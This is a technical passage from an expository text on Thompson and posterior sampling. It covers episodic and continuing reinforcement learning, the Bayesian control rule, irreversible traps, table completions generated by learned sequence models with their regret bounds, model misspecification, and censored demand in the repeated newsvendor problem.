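An episode has ten steps, and at each step the agent chooses A or B. In world 1 it gets a reward at the end only if it chose A every time, and in world 2 only if it chose B every time. The two worlds are equally likely, and the agent sees only the final reward.

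If the agent draws a new world before every step, it chooses A or B with equal probability each time, because no evidence arrives during the episode and its belief stays at 50/50. It gets the reward with probability 1/2¹⁰, or once in 1,024 episodes. Nearly all its failures are uninformative, because a mixed sequence fails in both worlds. The agent can tell the worlds apart only from the two pure sequences, so it needs 512 episodes on average to find out which world it is in.

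If the agent keeps one draw for the whole episode, it chooses the same action ten times and gets the reward with probability 1/2. Whether it succeeds or fails, it then knows which world it is in and succeeds in every later episode.

Both agents choose A with probability 1/2 in every step, which is the posterior probability that A is the right action, but the joint distributions of their ten actions differ. The oracle policy is either ten As or ten Bs, and only the agent that keeps its draw matches that distribution. When a reward depends on several actions together, the agent has to match the probabilities of whole policies, not only those of single actions.

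An agent that keeps a sample cannot use what it learns until the next draw. It still responds to the states it reaches, but it chooses actions as if the process it drew at the start were the true one. When episodes last one step, this delay disappears, and PSRL is the same as Thompson sampling.

### When there are no episodes

Many processes never restart, so the agent needs some other signal for when to draw a new sample. *Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Without Episodes* (Osband and Van Roy, 2016) describes the problem with redrawing at fixed intervals. If the interval is too short, the agent may never complete a useful sequence of actions. If it is too long, the agent acts on outdated beliefs. Each change of policy may also reduce reward, and with fixed intervals the total loss grows in proportion to the number of steps.

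Optimistic algorithms often let the data determine when to change policy, for example by switching whenever the number of visits to some state-action pair has doubled. Using this rule in PSRL creates a subtle error in the proof. By the lemma, the drawn process and the true one have the same average value at the moment of the draw, but their averages over time can differ if the time until the next draw depends on the true process.

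Osband and Van Roy demonstrate this with a process that has one state and one action. The reward is always 1 or always 0, with equal probability. The agent draws a new sample as soon as it sees a reward of 1, and otherwise after 1,000 steps. If the true reward is 1, a wrong draw lasts for one step. If the true reward is 0, a wrong draw lasts for 1,000. Over 1,000 steps, the drawn processes therefore promise

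¼ × 1,000 − ¼ × 1 = 249.75

more reward on average than the true process gives, where the proof needs a difference of zero. Real regret is zero in this example, because there is only one action to take. The error is in the proof, and Osband and Van Roy recommend treating the published theorem that relied on it as a conjecture.

A schedule that ignores the data avoids the error. *Posterior Sampling for Large Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2017) uses a schedule fixed in advance, so the average cost of the drawn process equals that of the true one in expectation. In *Posterior Sampling for Continuing Environments*, Xu, Dong and Van Roy (2022) instead randomize the schedule. At every step, their agent draws a new process with probability *p* and keeps the old one with probability γ = 1 − *p*. The timing of the draws is independent of the process, so the lemma applies.

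The coin also determines what the agent should maximise between draws. The agent reaches the *h*th step after a draw without redrawing with probability γ^*h*, so the expected total reward before the next draw is the sum of all later rewards, each weighted by γ^*h*. This is the ordinary discounted reward, and standard methods can calculate the policy that maximises it.

With a fixed redraw probability *p*, the loss per step does not fall to zero. Xu and colleagues set *p* = √(SK/T), so the agent redraws less often over longer horizons. With S = 100 states, K = 4 actions and T = 1,000,000 steps, *p* is 0.02 and the agent redraws every 50 steps on average. The probability that it completes a ten-step chain on a single draw is 0.98⁹, or 0.83. Their regret bound is of order *w*S√(KT), where the reward averaging time *w* bounds how far the best policy's total reward can deviate from its long-run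 average. Here *w* replaces the episode length in Osband and colleagues' first bound.

The agent can apply this rule in problems with too many states to count visits to each one, but the proof requires the process to be weakly communicating. This means that, apart from any states that the agent leaves for good whatever it does, every state can be reached from every other under some policy.

### The Bayesian control rule

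Ortega and Braun arrived at posterior sampling without assuming rewards. The designer has a list of possible worlds, a prior over them, and for each world *m* a tailored agent that behaves well there. The designer must build one agent that behaves as much like the right tailored agent as possible, without knowing which one is right. They measure the difference in behavior by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged over worlds and summed over time.

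Consider one step. World *m* has weight w(m), and its tailored agent takes action *a* with probability pₘ(a). The new agent's probabilities q(a) should minimise

Σₘ w(m) Σₐ pₘ(a) log [pₘ(a)/q(a)].

Only the term −Σₐ p̄(a) log q(a) depends on *q*, and it is smallest when *q* equals p̄. Here p̄(a) = Σₘ w(m) pₘ(a) is the weighted average of the tailored agents. If each tailored agent takes the best action for its world, p̄(a) is the total weight of the worlds in which *a* is best, so the solution is probability matching.

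In round 4 of the two-arm example, the expression is −0.3 log q(1) − 0.7 log q(2), which reaches its minimum of 0.611 at q(1) = 0.3 and q(2) = 0.7. Always pulling arm 2 would earn more in that last round, but its divergence is infinite, because in 30% of worlds the tailored agent takes an action this policy never takes. Ortega and Braun stress that their criterion differs from maximising expected reward. The derivation therefore explains where matching comes from, but it gives no reason to prefer matching to the plan with the highest expected reward.

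The weights leave out the probabilities of the agent's own past actions, which come from its own random draws and so are no evidence about the world. The weight of world *m* is proportional to its prior times the probabilities of the observations given the actions:

w(m) ∝ P(m) × P(o₁ | m, a₁) × P(o₂ | m, a₁, o₁, a₂) × …

In the ten-step chain, the naive update, which also counts actions as evidence, makes the agent play a pure sequence but can leave its posterior undefined. The first A rules out world 2, so the agent chooses A nine more times. If no reward comes, world 1 is ruled out too. Both weights are then zero, so they can't be normalized.

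The Bayesian control rule draws a new world in every step, so it is slow on long chains. In Ortega and Braun's original version of the chain, which has no episodes, a wrong action sends the agent back to the start. The rule then takes about 2ᵏ steps to get through a chain of length *k*, while the best plan takes *k*. They suggest keeping each draw for several steps, but note that this can fail if the environment changes. In their example, the chain requires a run of about 10√*t* equal actions at time *t*. The best plan gets through in 100 steps. The control rule chooses at random, and its longest run of equal actions grows only like log₂ *t*. After a million steps, its longest run is about 20, while the chain requires 10,000.

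### When the control rule converges

Ortega and Braun (2010), in *Convergence of the Bayesian Control Rule*, give two conditions under which the rule's action probabilities approach those of the right tailored agent. They assume a finite list of worlds that includes the true one, *m*\*. For each rival world *m*, they track the evidence against it,

dₜ = Σ log [P(oₛ | m\*, history) / P(oₛ | m, history)],

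where the sum runs over the steps *s* up to *t*. If this sum grows without limit, the weight of world *m* falls to zero.

The first condition, boundedness, requires the evidence to stay within a fixed distance of its average, with high probability, under every policy on the list. The proof uses this to ensure that bad luck cannot remove the true world. Taken literally, the condition excludes even independent coin tosses, because their fluctuations grow like the square root of the number of tosses. But this step of the proof needs only the much weaker fact that, in the true world, the expected value of 1/w(m\*) never rises, whatever the agent does. If the true world has a prior weight of 1/2, its weight therefore has at most a 10% chance of ever falling below 0.05.

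The second condition, consistency, applies to any world *m* that agrees with the true world about everything that happens under the true world's best policy. An agent that follows this policy will never find evidence against *m*. Consistency requires that the same policy also be best in *m*, so that an agent that mistakes *m* for the true world still chooses the right policy.

Ordinary bandits can violate consistency, as in the earlier example where arm 1 succeeds half the time and arm 2 succeeds either 3/4 or 1/4 of the time. If arm 2's true probability is 1/4, the right policy always pulls arm 1 and learns nothing about arm 2, but arm 2 is optimal in the other world. The control rule still converges, because its random draws keep it trying arm 2 until the posterior probability of the wrong world is close to zero, and the agent can always go back to arm 1 after trying arm 2. Consistency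 is therefore sufficient for convergence but not necessary.

*A Minimum Relative Entropy Controller for Undiscounted Markov Decision Processes* (Ortega and Braun, 2010) also studies a setting where the agent can go back. It assumes that the process is ergodic under every policy, meaning that the agent eventually returns to every state whatever it does. Ortega and Braun tested the rule on a grid of 49 squares, where reaching the goal gave a reward of 2.5 and crossing a one-way barrier gave 1, so an agent could end up circling around the barriers forever. The control rule averaged a reward of 0.358 per step at the end of ten runs. R-learning, a standard method, learned faster at first but averaged 0.306 with the best of three exploration settings.

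### Traps

Osband and Van Roy describe a process in which an agent chooses once between two doors. One door leads to a reward of 1 in every later step, the other leads to no reward, and the agent can't go back. If the doors look the same, every algorithm has an expected regret of at least half the number of steps. Since this bound holds for any agent, the example is not an argument against posterior sampling in particular.

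Other traps harm posterior sampling much more than they harm the best plan. Suppose an agent can stay outside and receive a reward of 0.9 per step, or go through a door from which it can never return. With probability 0.1 the door leads to a reward of 1 per step, and otherwise it leads to no reward. Going through earns 0.1 per step on average, so the best plan is to stay outside.

At each draw, a posterior-sampling agent goes through the door with probability 0.1, the posterior probability that this is best. If it stays outside, it learns nothing about the door, so the probability stays at 0.1. The chance that it is still outside after *n* draws is 0.9ⁿ, or about 0.005 after 50 draws. It is certain to go through eventually, and its long-run average reward falls from 0.9 to 0.1 per step, even though every draw matches the oracle exactly. In a bandit, an unlucky draw affects one round and provides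 evidence against repeating it, but here the agent gets that evidence only after it has gone through the door and can no longer use it.

The rule has a strong guarantee even in this example. In *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) let each observation depend on the whole history and assume only that the true environment belongs to a countable list. Their agent discounts later rewards. It draws an environment from the posterior, follows the best policy for that environment over a horizon long enough to contain almost all the discounted reward, and then draws again. They prove that the expected gap between the best achievable value and the agent's value shrinks to zero over time.

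The proof uses the fact that an agent learns to predict the outcomes of its own behaviour. If an environment keeps some posterior weight, the agent follows that environment's best policy for a whole horizon with a probability that does not vanish. The remaining environments' predictions about what happens under one another's best policies must therefore converge. The best policy for a sampled environment is then almost as good as the best policy for the true one.

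But the theorem measures the gap from the history the agent has already reached. Once the agent is behind the bad door, no action earns anything, so whatever it does there counts as optimal. An agent that meets the criterion must also eventually go through the door, because staying outside leaves a gap of 0.1 forever if the door is good. It can't tell a good door from a bad one while it is outside, so it is just as certain to go through a bad one. The plan with the highest expected reward is to stay outside, which fails the criterion if the door is good.

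For regret, which counts all the reward lost since the first step, Leike and colleagues need an extra assumption of recoverability, which roughly means that early mistakes do not permanently lower what the agent can achieve. They call this assumption unavoidable, and *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that an agent in a general environment can get stuck in a trap, so no algorithm can guarantee that its regret grows more slowly than the number of steps. The regret bound for random redrawing excludes traps by requiring a weakly communicating process, and the bound for PSRL excludes them by restarting the process each episode. If the process with the door restarted every *L* steps, the agent would lose at most 0.9*L* in reward by going through a bad door, and it would never do so again.

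If no restart exists, the designer can still change the oracle map, for instance by allowing only policies that stay outside. The sampled policy then stays outside too, because it comes from the same map. This protects the agent only from irreversible actions the designer identified in advance.

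## Completions drawn from a learned sequence model

The regret bounds for probability matching assume that the decision-maker can draw every missing entry from its exact distribution given the entries already in the table. A news site won't know that distribution for ten articles published this morning, but it may have records of thousands of older articles, each with a headline and a long run of clicks and non-clicks. It can use these records to train a sequence model that predicts the next outcome from the earlier ones. Cai and colleagues complete the table with such a model and prove a regret bound that depends on how well the model predicts.

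### Training on past tasks

Each past arm supplies one training row, which consists of its prior information Z, such as a headline, and its outcomes Y₁, …, Y_T. Cai and colleagues assume that these rows come from the same distribution p* as the arms in future tasks. Training adjusts the model p̂ to reduce its log-loss,

ℓ(p̂) = E[−Σₜ log p̂(Yₜ | Z, Y₁, …, Yₜ₋₁)].

The lower the probability a forecast gave to the outcome that occurred, the more it adds to the sum. The training program estimates this loss on a batch of rows, changes the model's parameters slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats.

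To reach a low loss, the model must forecast well after histories of every length. It has only the headline when it predicts the first entry, but after 400 entries the headline hardly matters. The model therefore has to weigh prior information against a growing number of outcomes, as Bayes' rule does.

One of Cai and colleagues' models does this explicitly. Its forecast after *s* successes in *n* outcomes is (α(Z) + *s*)/(α(Z) + β(Z) + *n*), where a neural network computes α(Z) and β(Z) from the headline Z. This is the urn from the two-arm example, with starting balls that depend on the headline, so training in effect uses past articles to fit a beta prior. Their more flexible model is a neural network that takes the headline and the share of successes and number of outcomes so far, and can output any probability.

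The model's parameters stay fixed once the new task begins. The sampler fills in the table as before, except that each forecast comes from the model, whose input is the headline and the arm's outcomes so far, real or imagined. After a real pull, the sampler adds the new outcome to the input for the next round's completions, so the model learns within a task without retraining.

### Excess loss as a divergence

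No model has a lower expected loss than p* itself. The excess loss of p̂ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions over whole rows:

ℓ(p̂) − ℓ(p*) = E[D(p*(Y₁, …, Y_T | Z) ‖ p̂(Y₁, …, Y_T | Z))],

where the average runs over Z. To see this, subtract the two sums of logarithms. The result is the average logarithm of a ratio between two products of forecasts. By the chain rule, each product is the probability of the whole row, and the average log ratio under p* is the definition of the divergence.

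This explains how training on next outcomes can teach a model the joint distribution, although a single next-outcome forecast does not determine it. Suppose that an arm has four rounds and its success rate comes from the uniform prior, so that the urn gives the exact forecasts. A poor model forecasts 1/2 every time. Its expected excess loss in each round is:

| Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Whole row |
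|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.057 | 0.087 | 0.106 | 0.250 |

The poor model matches the urn exactly in round 1, when both forecasts are 1/2. Its errors appear in later rounds because its forecasts don't depend on earlier outcomes.

### From prediction error to completions

Suppose that the true arms are independent and that each arm's outcomes are exchangeable. Let some policy run for *t* − 1 rounds, and let τ̂ₜ be the completion that the model then generates. Cai and colleagues prove that

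E[D(P(τ | Hₜ₋₁) ‖ P(τ̂ₜ | Hₜ₋₁))] ≤ K [ℓ(p̂) − ℓ(p*)].

The true distribution of the table comes first in the divergence and the model's comes second. Cai and colleagues reverse the order in their main text, but they prove this version in their appendix, and the reversed one can fail. For example, suppose the arm is the coin with the same unknown face on both sides and the model is the urn. Over four tosses, the urn's excess loss is log 2.5, or 0.92. But the urn gives positive probability to rows with both heads and tails, which cannot occur, so the reversed divergence is infinite.

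The proof reveals all KT entries of the table one at a time. The first *t* − 1 are the real pulls, and the rest are the gaps that the sampler fills. It compares three ways of generating the entries:

- In the true world, every entry comes from p*.
- In the learned world, every entry comes from p̂.
- In the mixed world, the real entries come from p* and the imagined ones from p̂, which is how the decision-maker's completion arises.

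The true and mixed worlds differ only in the imagined entries, so the error of the completions is at most the divergence between complete records in these two worlds. Replacing the mixed world with the learned one cannot reduce this divergence, because it adds the nonnegative errors on the real entries.

The remaining quantity is the divergence between the true and learned worlds, which equals K times the excess loss. The rule for selecting the next entry depends only on entries already revealed, so its probabilities are the same in both worlds and cancel in the divergence. This leaves one forecasting error for each entry. The order in which the policy reveals a row's entries doesn't change their joint distribution, because the true outcomes are exchangeable. Each of the K rows therefore contributes the ordinary excess loss.

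Theories of reinforcement learning usually require the training data to resemble the data that the new policy will collect. This bound does not, because the policy cannot produce an unfamiliar kind of history. If the policy abandons an arm after two failures, that arm's history is the start of a row that begins with two failures, and such rows appear in the training data in the right proportion.

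The same bound applies to anything the decision-maker computes from the table, including the oracle action. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of pulling a given arm differs on average by at most √(K [ℓ(p̂) − ℓ(p*)]/2) from the arm's true posterior probability of being best.

### The penalty in the regret bound

To bound regret, Cai and colleagues treat the model as a simulator, an imaginary world whose outcomes come from p̂. For any policy π,

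regret in the true world ≤ regret in the simulator + √((K/2) [ℓ(p̂) − ℓ(p*)]).

The table, the prior information and the policy's random numbers together determine the regret. The average regret can therefore differ between the two worlds only as far as their tables differ in distribution, and Pinsker's inequality bounds that difference by the square root. Cai and colleagues' calculation assumes that the regret on each table lies between 0 and 1. The regret can be negative when a policy switches arms at lucky moments, but allowing for this at most doubles the penalty.

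In the simulator, the model's completions are exact posterior samples, so Cai and colleagues apply the exact-model bound there. The result is

Δ ≤ √(K log K/(2T)) + √((K/2) [ℓ(p̂) − ℓ(p*)]).

With ten arms and 500 rounds the first term is 0.152, and the second depends on the excess loss over a whole row of 500 outcomes:

| Excess loss per row | Penalty per round |
|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.022 |
| 0.001 | 0.071 |
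| 0.01 | 0.224 |
| 0.1 | 0.707 |

Keeping the penalty below 0.1 requires an excess loss of at most 0.002 per row, or four millionths per outcome. Nobody can check this outside a simulation, because ℓ(p*) is unknown. The bound is more useful for comparing models, because when two models are tested on the same new rows, the one with the lower loss has the better guarantee.

Zhang and colleagues prove a similar bound for contextual bandits, with a penalty twice as large. They could not reuse the proof above, because an arm's outcomes are no longer interchangeable once the decision-maker has seen the features of the visitors who produced them. Instead, they analyze the regret of a single round. This regret has an extra term if the decision-maker's probabilities differ from the true posterior probabilities, and they use the excess loss to bound that term.

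### Why the penalty does not fade

The penalty does not shrink as *T* grows. Enough data usually corrects a wrong prior, but Thompson sampling almost never pulls an arm that its model rules out, so it collects almost no data that could correct the mistake.

Cai and colleagues give an example with two kinds of arm. Safe arms succeed half the time. Risky arms succeed either 3/4 or 1/4 of the time, with equal probability. The model is correct except that it gives a risky arm only a 1/*T*² probability of having the 3/4 success rate.

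Suppose *T* = 500 and the decision-maker must choose between one safe arm and one risky arm. It tries the risky arm with probability 1/250,000 per round, so there is a 99.8% chance that it never does in 500 rounds. The risky arm is the better one half the time, and the decision-maker then loses 1/4 in almost every round. The average regret is about 0.125 per round however long the horizon, because the model's probability that the risky arm is good shrinks as *T* grows.

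A simulation using the model would show almost no regret, since the model hardly ever generates good risky arms. Testing the model on new rows would reveal the mistake. Its log-loss is about 11.7 higher than that of the true distribution on a row from a good risky arm, and 0.7 lower on a row from a bad one.

The example is weaker support for the bound than it may appear. The model's excess loss per row is about 2.8 for 500 rounds and grows in proportion to log *T*, so with two arms the penalty is above 1 and the bound guarantees nothing. The example does prove that regret per round can stay constant while the model's average error per outcome shrinks to zero. If we instead hold the excess loss per row fixed, the true probability of a good risky arm in this construction must shrink like 1/log *T*. The regret shrinks at the same rate, so squaring the horizon only halves it.

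Cai and colleagues compare their result with two earlier ones. Che-Yu Liu and Lihong Li showed in 2016 that total regret under a bad prior is of order √(*T*/ρ), where ρ is the prior probability of the true model. This reaches *T*, the maximum possible regret, when ρ falls to 1/*T*. Max Simchowitz and others showed in 2021 that a prior at total variation distance ε from the true one (no event's probability differs by more than ε) can raise the regret per round by an amount proportional to ε*T*.

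The simulator argument, by contrast, bounds the penalty for such a prior by 2ε at any horizon. The results are consistent because they use different baselines. Simchowitz and colleagues compare with Thompson sampling under the correct prior, which may lose almost nothing. Cai and colleagues add their penalty to √(K log K/(2T)), which already allows for a substantial loss.

### When every candidate model is wrong

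In the risky-arm example, the model includes the truth but gives it too little probability. Dai, Chen and Qian (2026), in *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, study Thompson sampling when the truth is not among the candidates. They consider two actions and two candidate models that disagree about which action is better. The long-run behavior depends on which model better fits the data from each action.

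Their application is a firm that sets prices while learning about demand. Suppose the firm believes that each extra unit of price lowers demand by 1, and that demand at a price of zero is either 6 or 4. If it is 6, the best price is 3, and if it is 4, the best price is 2. In each period the firm draws one of the two models from its posterior, charges that model's best price and observes the demand, which includes random noise with variance 1. The firm is wrong about the effect of price, and two versions of the truth lead to very different behaviour:

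| | Extra unit of price lowers demand by 2 | Extra unit of price lowers demand by 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| True average demand at price 3 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| True average demand at price 2 | 3.5 | 2.75 |
| Average revenue at price 3 | 4.5 | 6.75 |
| Average revenue at price 2 | 7.0 | 5.5 |
| Long-run behaviour | Switches between prices forever | Settles on one price, each equally likely |

In the middle column, the high price brings in less demand than the firm expects, which supports the low-demand model. Under that model the low price is best, so the firm switches to it. The low price then brings in more demand than expected, which supports the high-demand model. Acting on either model produces evidence against it, so the posterior never settles. The firm charges the worse price half the time and loses 1.25 per period on average.

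In the last column, charging the price a model recommends produces evidence for that model. A firm that starts with equal beliefs in the models settles on the low price with probability 1/2 and then loses 1.25 per period forever. Dai and colleagues describe a third case, in which one model fits better at both prices and the posterior converges to that model.

In both columns, even the better-fitting model misses average demand by at least half a unit at each price. This adds at least 0.125 to the divergence in every period, so the penalty in a bound like Cai and colleagues' would grow with the horizon instead of staying constant. A flexible sequence model trained on past demand would not be limited to the two wrong models, but it could still forecast demand wrongly for a product unlike any in its training data.

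### Tests against exact Thompson sampling

Cai and colleagues first tested their method on a problem where they knew the exact answer. Each simulated arm usually had either a low success rate, about 0.07 on average, or a high one, about 0.93. Two observed features slightly shifted these values. The researchers trained their models on 2,500 arms and ran 500 tasks with ten arms each.

The flexible network had nearly the same regret as Thompson sampling with the true prior. Its credible intervals, the ranges that should contain an arm's true average reward with a stated probability, also nearly matched those of the exact method. The interval comparison used 250 generated completions for each of 1,000 new arms. The beta-prior network did worse on both tests because a single beta distribution cannot represent rates that cluster at two separate values.

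The earlier comparison of generating one outcome per arm, 500 independent outcomes, and 500 outcomes in sequence used this flexible network. Generating outcomes in sequence also beat two rules that generated no outcomes. One always pulled the arm with the highest forecast, and the other did so 90% of the time and pulled a random arm otherwise.

### News articles

The second test used the Microsoft News Dataset. Cai and colleagues removed articles with fewer than 100 recorded views, then trained on 9,122 of the rest and held out 2,280. They converted the headlines into numbers with DistilBERT, a small language model that they trained further along with the rest of the network. They again ran 500 tasks, each with ten of the held-out articles.

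The credible intervals for the held-out articles contained the true click rate about as often as they should, without any adjustment. Models that used headlines gave slightly narrower intervals than one that used only categories such as sports or politics. An ensemble of 50 separately trained networks, a common way to measure uncertainty in deep learning, gave intervals that missed the true rate far too often. Cai and colleagues explain that the networks may agree closely on the average click rate of articles with a given headline, while the rate of one particular article can be far from that average.

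The models that used headline text also had the lowest regret, but they improved only modestly on ordinary Thompson sampling with a uniform prior, which uses neither headlines nor past articles. Cai and colleagues suggest that other datasets would show more benefit from text. Headlines might also matter more with hundreds of articles, when there is no time to try them all.

The test was easier than running a real news site. The researchers shifted the click rates to centre on 0.5, although real rates are much lower. They then generated clicks from the shifted rates, which guaranteed that outcomes were exchangeable and articles independent, as the theory requires. They also used the held-out articles to decide when to stop training, which may have made the results look slightly better.

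### Tests with contexts

Zhang and colleagues tested the contextual version on 500 tasks, each with ten arms and 500 rounds. In one setting, visitors had five features and arms had two, and the click probability followed a logistic formula with coefficients that varied by arm. The other setting used real headlines scored by two existing language classifiers, one of which measured formality. The clicks again came from a formula, but this one made the effects of the headline and the visitor harder to learn. The researchers trained the model on 20,000 headlines and tested it on others.

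Completing the table and fitting a policy to it gave the lowest regret in both settings. It beat three rules that used the same trained model without generating outcomes: the greedy rule, the greedy rule with 10% random choices, and a rule that turned the forecast rewards directly into probabilities. It also beat two standard contextual methods, linear Thompson sampling and LinUCB, which had no access to past tasks. When Zhang and colleagues trained the model on fewer arms, both its prediction loss and its regret tended to rise, consistent with the theory.

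The simplified setup favoured their method by giving the algorithm the features of all 500 visitors at the start of each task. A real website would have to sample future visitors as well.

### Predicting the oracle action directly

Completing the table is one way to sample the oracle action. A decision-pretrained transformer, which Jonathan Lee and others introduced in 2023, instead learns to predict that action from the history. Each training example pairs a history from a simulated or recorded task with the arm that was best in that task. By the same calculation as for the Bayesian control rule, the expected log-loss for a given history is lowest when the model outputs the posterior distribution of the oracle action, so sampling an action from a perfectly trained model is Thompson sampling.

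This makes each decision take much less computation, because one evaluation of the model replaces thousands of generated outcomes. But each training label identifies only the best arm, whereas a row of outcomes also shows how good every arm was. Cai and colleagues compared the two methods using nearly identical networks. The methods performed about equally well with 2,500 training arms, but with 25, the model that predicted outcomes had much lower regret. Cai and colleagues think the extra information in the rewards explains the difference.

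If the designer adds a fairness constraint after training, an outcome model can complete the table as before and only the oracle map changes, whereas a model that predicts actions needs new labels and new training. The action model also learns from histories that some other policy collected, so the proof that low training loss is enough under any policy does not carry over to it.

In *Amortized Thompson Sampling and Efficient Information-Directed Sampling for Simulator-Based Design*, Kobiela and Gutmann (2026) apply direct prediction to experiments with continuous settings. They had a simulator of the process but no formula for the probability of its results. They first trained a network to find the best action for any values of the simulator's unknown parameters. Then they repeatedly drew parameter values from the prior, simulated a history and labelled it with the best action for those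 values. Finally, they used these pairs to train a normalizing flow, a network that can both draw random actions given a history and calculate their probability density. Half the actions in the training histories were random and half came from approximate Thompson sampling, so that these histories would resemble the ones the flow would be given in use.

One test used a simulated bacterium that produces a fluorescent protein. The action was how strongly to activate the gene, and activating it too strongly overloaded the cell. Three parameters were unknown, and each run had four experiments. Actions drawn from the flow had about the same distribution as actions found by sampling the parameters and then optimising for them.

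The density also let Kobiela and Gutmann estimate how much each experiment would reveal about the best action. They could then generate several Thompson samples and keep the most suitable one. Over 1,000 simulated runs, in which the last experiment always used the action with the highest predicted reward, the results were:

| Rule for the first three experiments | Regret in the last experiment | Total regret |
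|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 0.027 | 1.31 |
| Candidate with the highest predicted reward | 0.105 | 0.96 |
| Candidate with the most information | 0.013 | 3.12 |
| Candidate with the best information ratio | 0.012 | 0.88 |

Choosing by the information ratio improved on plain Thompson sampling in both columns. Choosing only to gain information led to an equally good final choice but performed much worse along the way. These results assume that the simulator accurately models the real bacterium.

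### The cost of generation

Completing a table with ten arms and 500 columns in every round takes about 2.4 million draws over the task. With 50,000 columns, it takes about 24 billion. Cai and colleagues' limit of 500 outcomes per arm reduces that to 250 million, and each draw still requires evaluating the network.

The average of a shorter completion depends partly on chance. Suppose the decision-maker knows that two arms succeed 55% and 50% of the time. If it averages 500 generated outcomes per arm, the worse arm still comes out ahead about 6% of the time, so the decision-maker keeps exploring when it has nothing left to learn. It loses only about 0.003 expected successes per round. Cai and colleagues varied the length in their news test and found that longer completions lowered regret up to a point, then made almost no difference.

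They suggest reducing the computation by training a second network to imitate the choices that result from generation. When outcomes are 0 or 1, the beta-prior network needs no generation, because one can draw the success rate directly from the beta distribution.

### Incomplete and confounded records

The training method assumes complete rows, but a website has outcomes only for the visitors it showed an article to. Cai and colleagues suggest filling out a short row by drawing repeatedly from its recorded outcomes. This can mislead the model if the rows are very short. Suppose every arm succeeds half the time and has ten recorded outcomes. The observed success rates then vary with a standard deviation of about 0.16, and the filled-out rows preserve that variation. A model trained on them learns that arms differ substantially, although they are all the same.

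Zhang and colleagues assume that the website chose its past actions at random, which websites rarely do, and that each arm has 1,000 recorded visitors. They train on sequences of 500 drawn from these records. With so many outcomes, the spurious variation is small.

If the old system chose articles according to visitors' interests, the records are confounded. Suppose half of all visitors click on an article 60% of the time and the other half 20% of the time, so the average is 40%. If the old system showed the article mostly to interested visitors, who made up 90% of its audience, the recorded rate is 56%. A model trained without the visitors' features will learn the higher rate. Testing it on other records from the same system will not reveal the error, because those records have the same bias. The regret bound uses the excess loss on the visitors the new policy will serve, so a low loss on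 the old records doesn't guarantee a small penalty.

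## Outcomes seen only in part, as in ordering stock under censored demand

In the problems so far, the decision-maker either saw an outcome or did not. A shop that sells out may see only part of the outcome. If it stocks 20 loaves and turns customers away, it knows that demand was above 20 but not how far above. Statisticians call such an observation right-censored. Mukherjee and colleagues extend the method of sampled completions to this case. The actions are also harder to handle, because an order can be any quantity in an interval instead of one of a few arms.

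### The repeated newsvendor

The problem takes its name from a newspaper seller whose unsold papers are worthless the next day. In round *t* the shop orders Xₜ units, and then a demand Dₜ arrives, which lies between 0 and a known limit M. Each unsold unit costs *h*, and each unit of unmet demand costs *b*. An order *x* that meets a demand *d* therefore costs

ℓ(x, d) = h (x − d)⁺ + b (d − x)⁺,

where (a)⁺ is *a* if *a* is positive and 0 otherwise.

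Demand does not depend on the order, so the outcome table has a single row, D₁, …, D_T, for all actions. The shop sees its sales, Sₜ = min(Dₜ, Xₜ), and whether it ran out. A larger order reveals everything a smaller one would have, and sometimes more, so exploring means ordering more than seems best. After a sellout, the shop does not know its cost, because that depends on how many customers it lost.

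The oracle action follows from the value of one more unit. The extra unit costs *h* if demand is no higher than the present order, and saves *b* if demand is higher. Raising the order therefore pays until the share of demands that it covers reaches

γ = b/(b + h).

The oracle map returns the smallest order that covers at least a share γ of the completed demands, which is their γ-quantile. With *h* = 1 and *b* = 9, it covers demand in 90% of rounds. The same matching proof applies to ranges of orders instead of single arms.

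### Completions that agree with a sellout

A completion must agree with everything the shop knows. If the shop did not run out in a past round, the completed demand must equal the sales. If it did run out, the completed demand must be greater than the order and at most M. Future demands can take any value from 0 to M.

To fill in a sellout at order *x*, the sampler needs a forecast with a distribution function F, where F(z) is the probability that demand is at most *z*. It keeps only the part of the forecast above *x* and rescales it:

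P(D ≤ z | D > x) = (F(z) − F(x)) / (1 − F(x)).

In practice it draws a random number between F(x) and 1 and takes the demand at which F reaches that number.

Training also has to account for the censoring. Suppose that demand is uniform between 0 and 10 and that the shop always orders 5. Average demand is 5, but average sales are 3.75, and average sales in rounds without a sellout are 2.5. A model that treated sales as demand, or that was trained only on rounds without a sellout, would underestimate demand. Mukherjee and colleagues instead score each forecast by the probability it gave to what the shop saw. The loss is −log f(S) if the shop did not run out, where *f* is the forecast's density, and −log(1 − F(X)) if it did. After a sellout, the loss therefore depends only on how much probability the model put above the order, not on how that probability was spread.

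A shop that knows the family of demand distributions does not need completions. *Thompson Sampling for Repeated Newsvendor* (2025) studies this case, where only a parameter θ is unknown. With Weibull demand, for example, the probability that demand exceeds *x* is exp(−θxᵏ). If *k* is known and θ has a gamma prior with parameters α and β, the posterior is also gamma, with parameters α plus the number of exactly observed demands and β plus the sum of Sᵏ over all rounds, where S is the sales in a round. A sellout increases only the second parameter, so it lowers the estimate of θ and raises the forecast of demand.

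### Truncating one draw at a time

The tail formula is correct for a single demand. Using it on several sellouts in turn can go wrong, as a small example shows. Demand has one of two types, which are equally likely:

| | Demand of 1 | Demand of 2 | Demand of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low type | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| High type | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The shop ordered 1 in each of the first two rounds and ran out both times, so it knows only that both demands exceeded 1. This record has probability 0.4² = 0.16 under the low type and 1 under the high type. The posterior probability of the high type is therefore 1/1.16 = 0.862. If *h* and *b* are equal, the best order is 1 for the low type and 3 for the high type, so with a long horizon an exact sampler orders 3 with probability 0.862.

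Now suppose that the sampler works through the rounds in order. Its first forecast gives demands of 1, 2 and 3 the probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. Cutting off the 1 and rescaling leaves a 2 with probability 4/7 and a 3 with probability 3/7. The sampler treats the drawn value as real, updates its forecast and truncates again for round 2. A 3 in either round proves that the type is high, while two 2s leave the types equally likely. Two 2s come up with probability (4/7)² = 0.327, so the completion comes from the high type with probability

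1 − 0.327/2 = 0.837.

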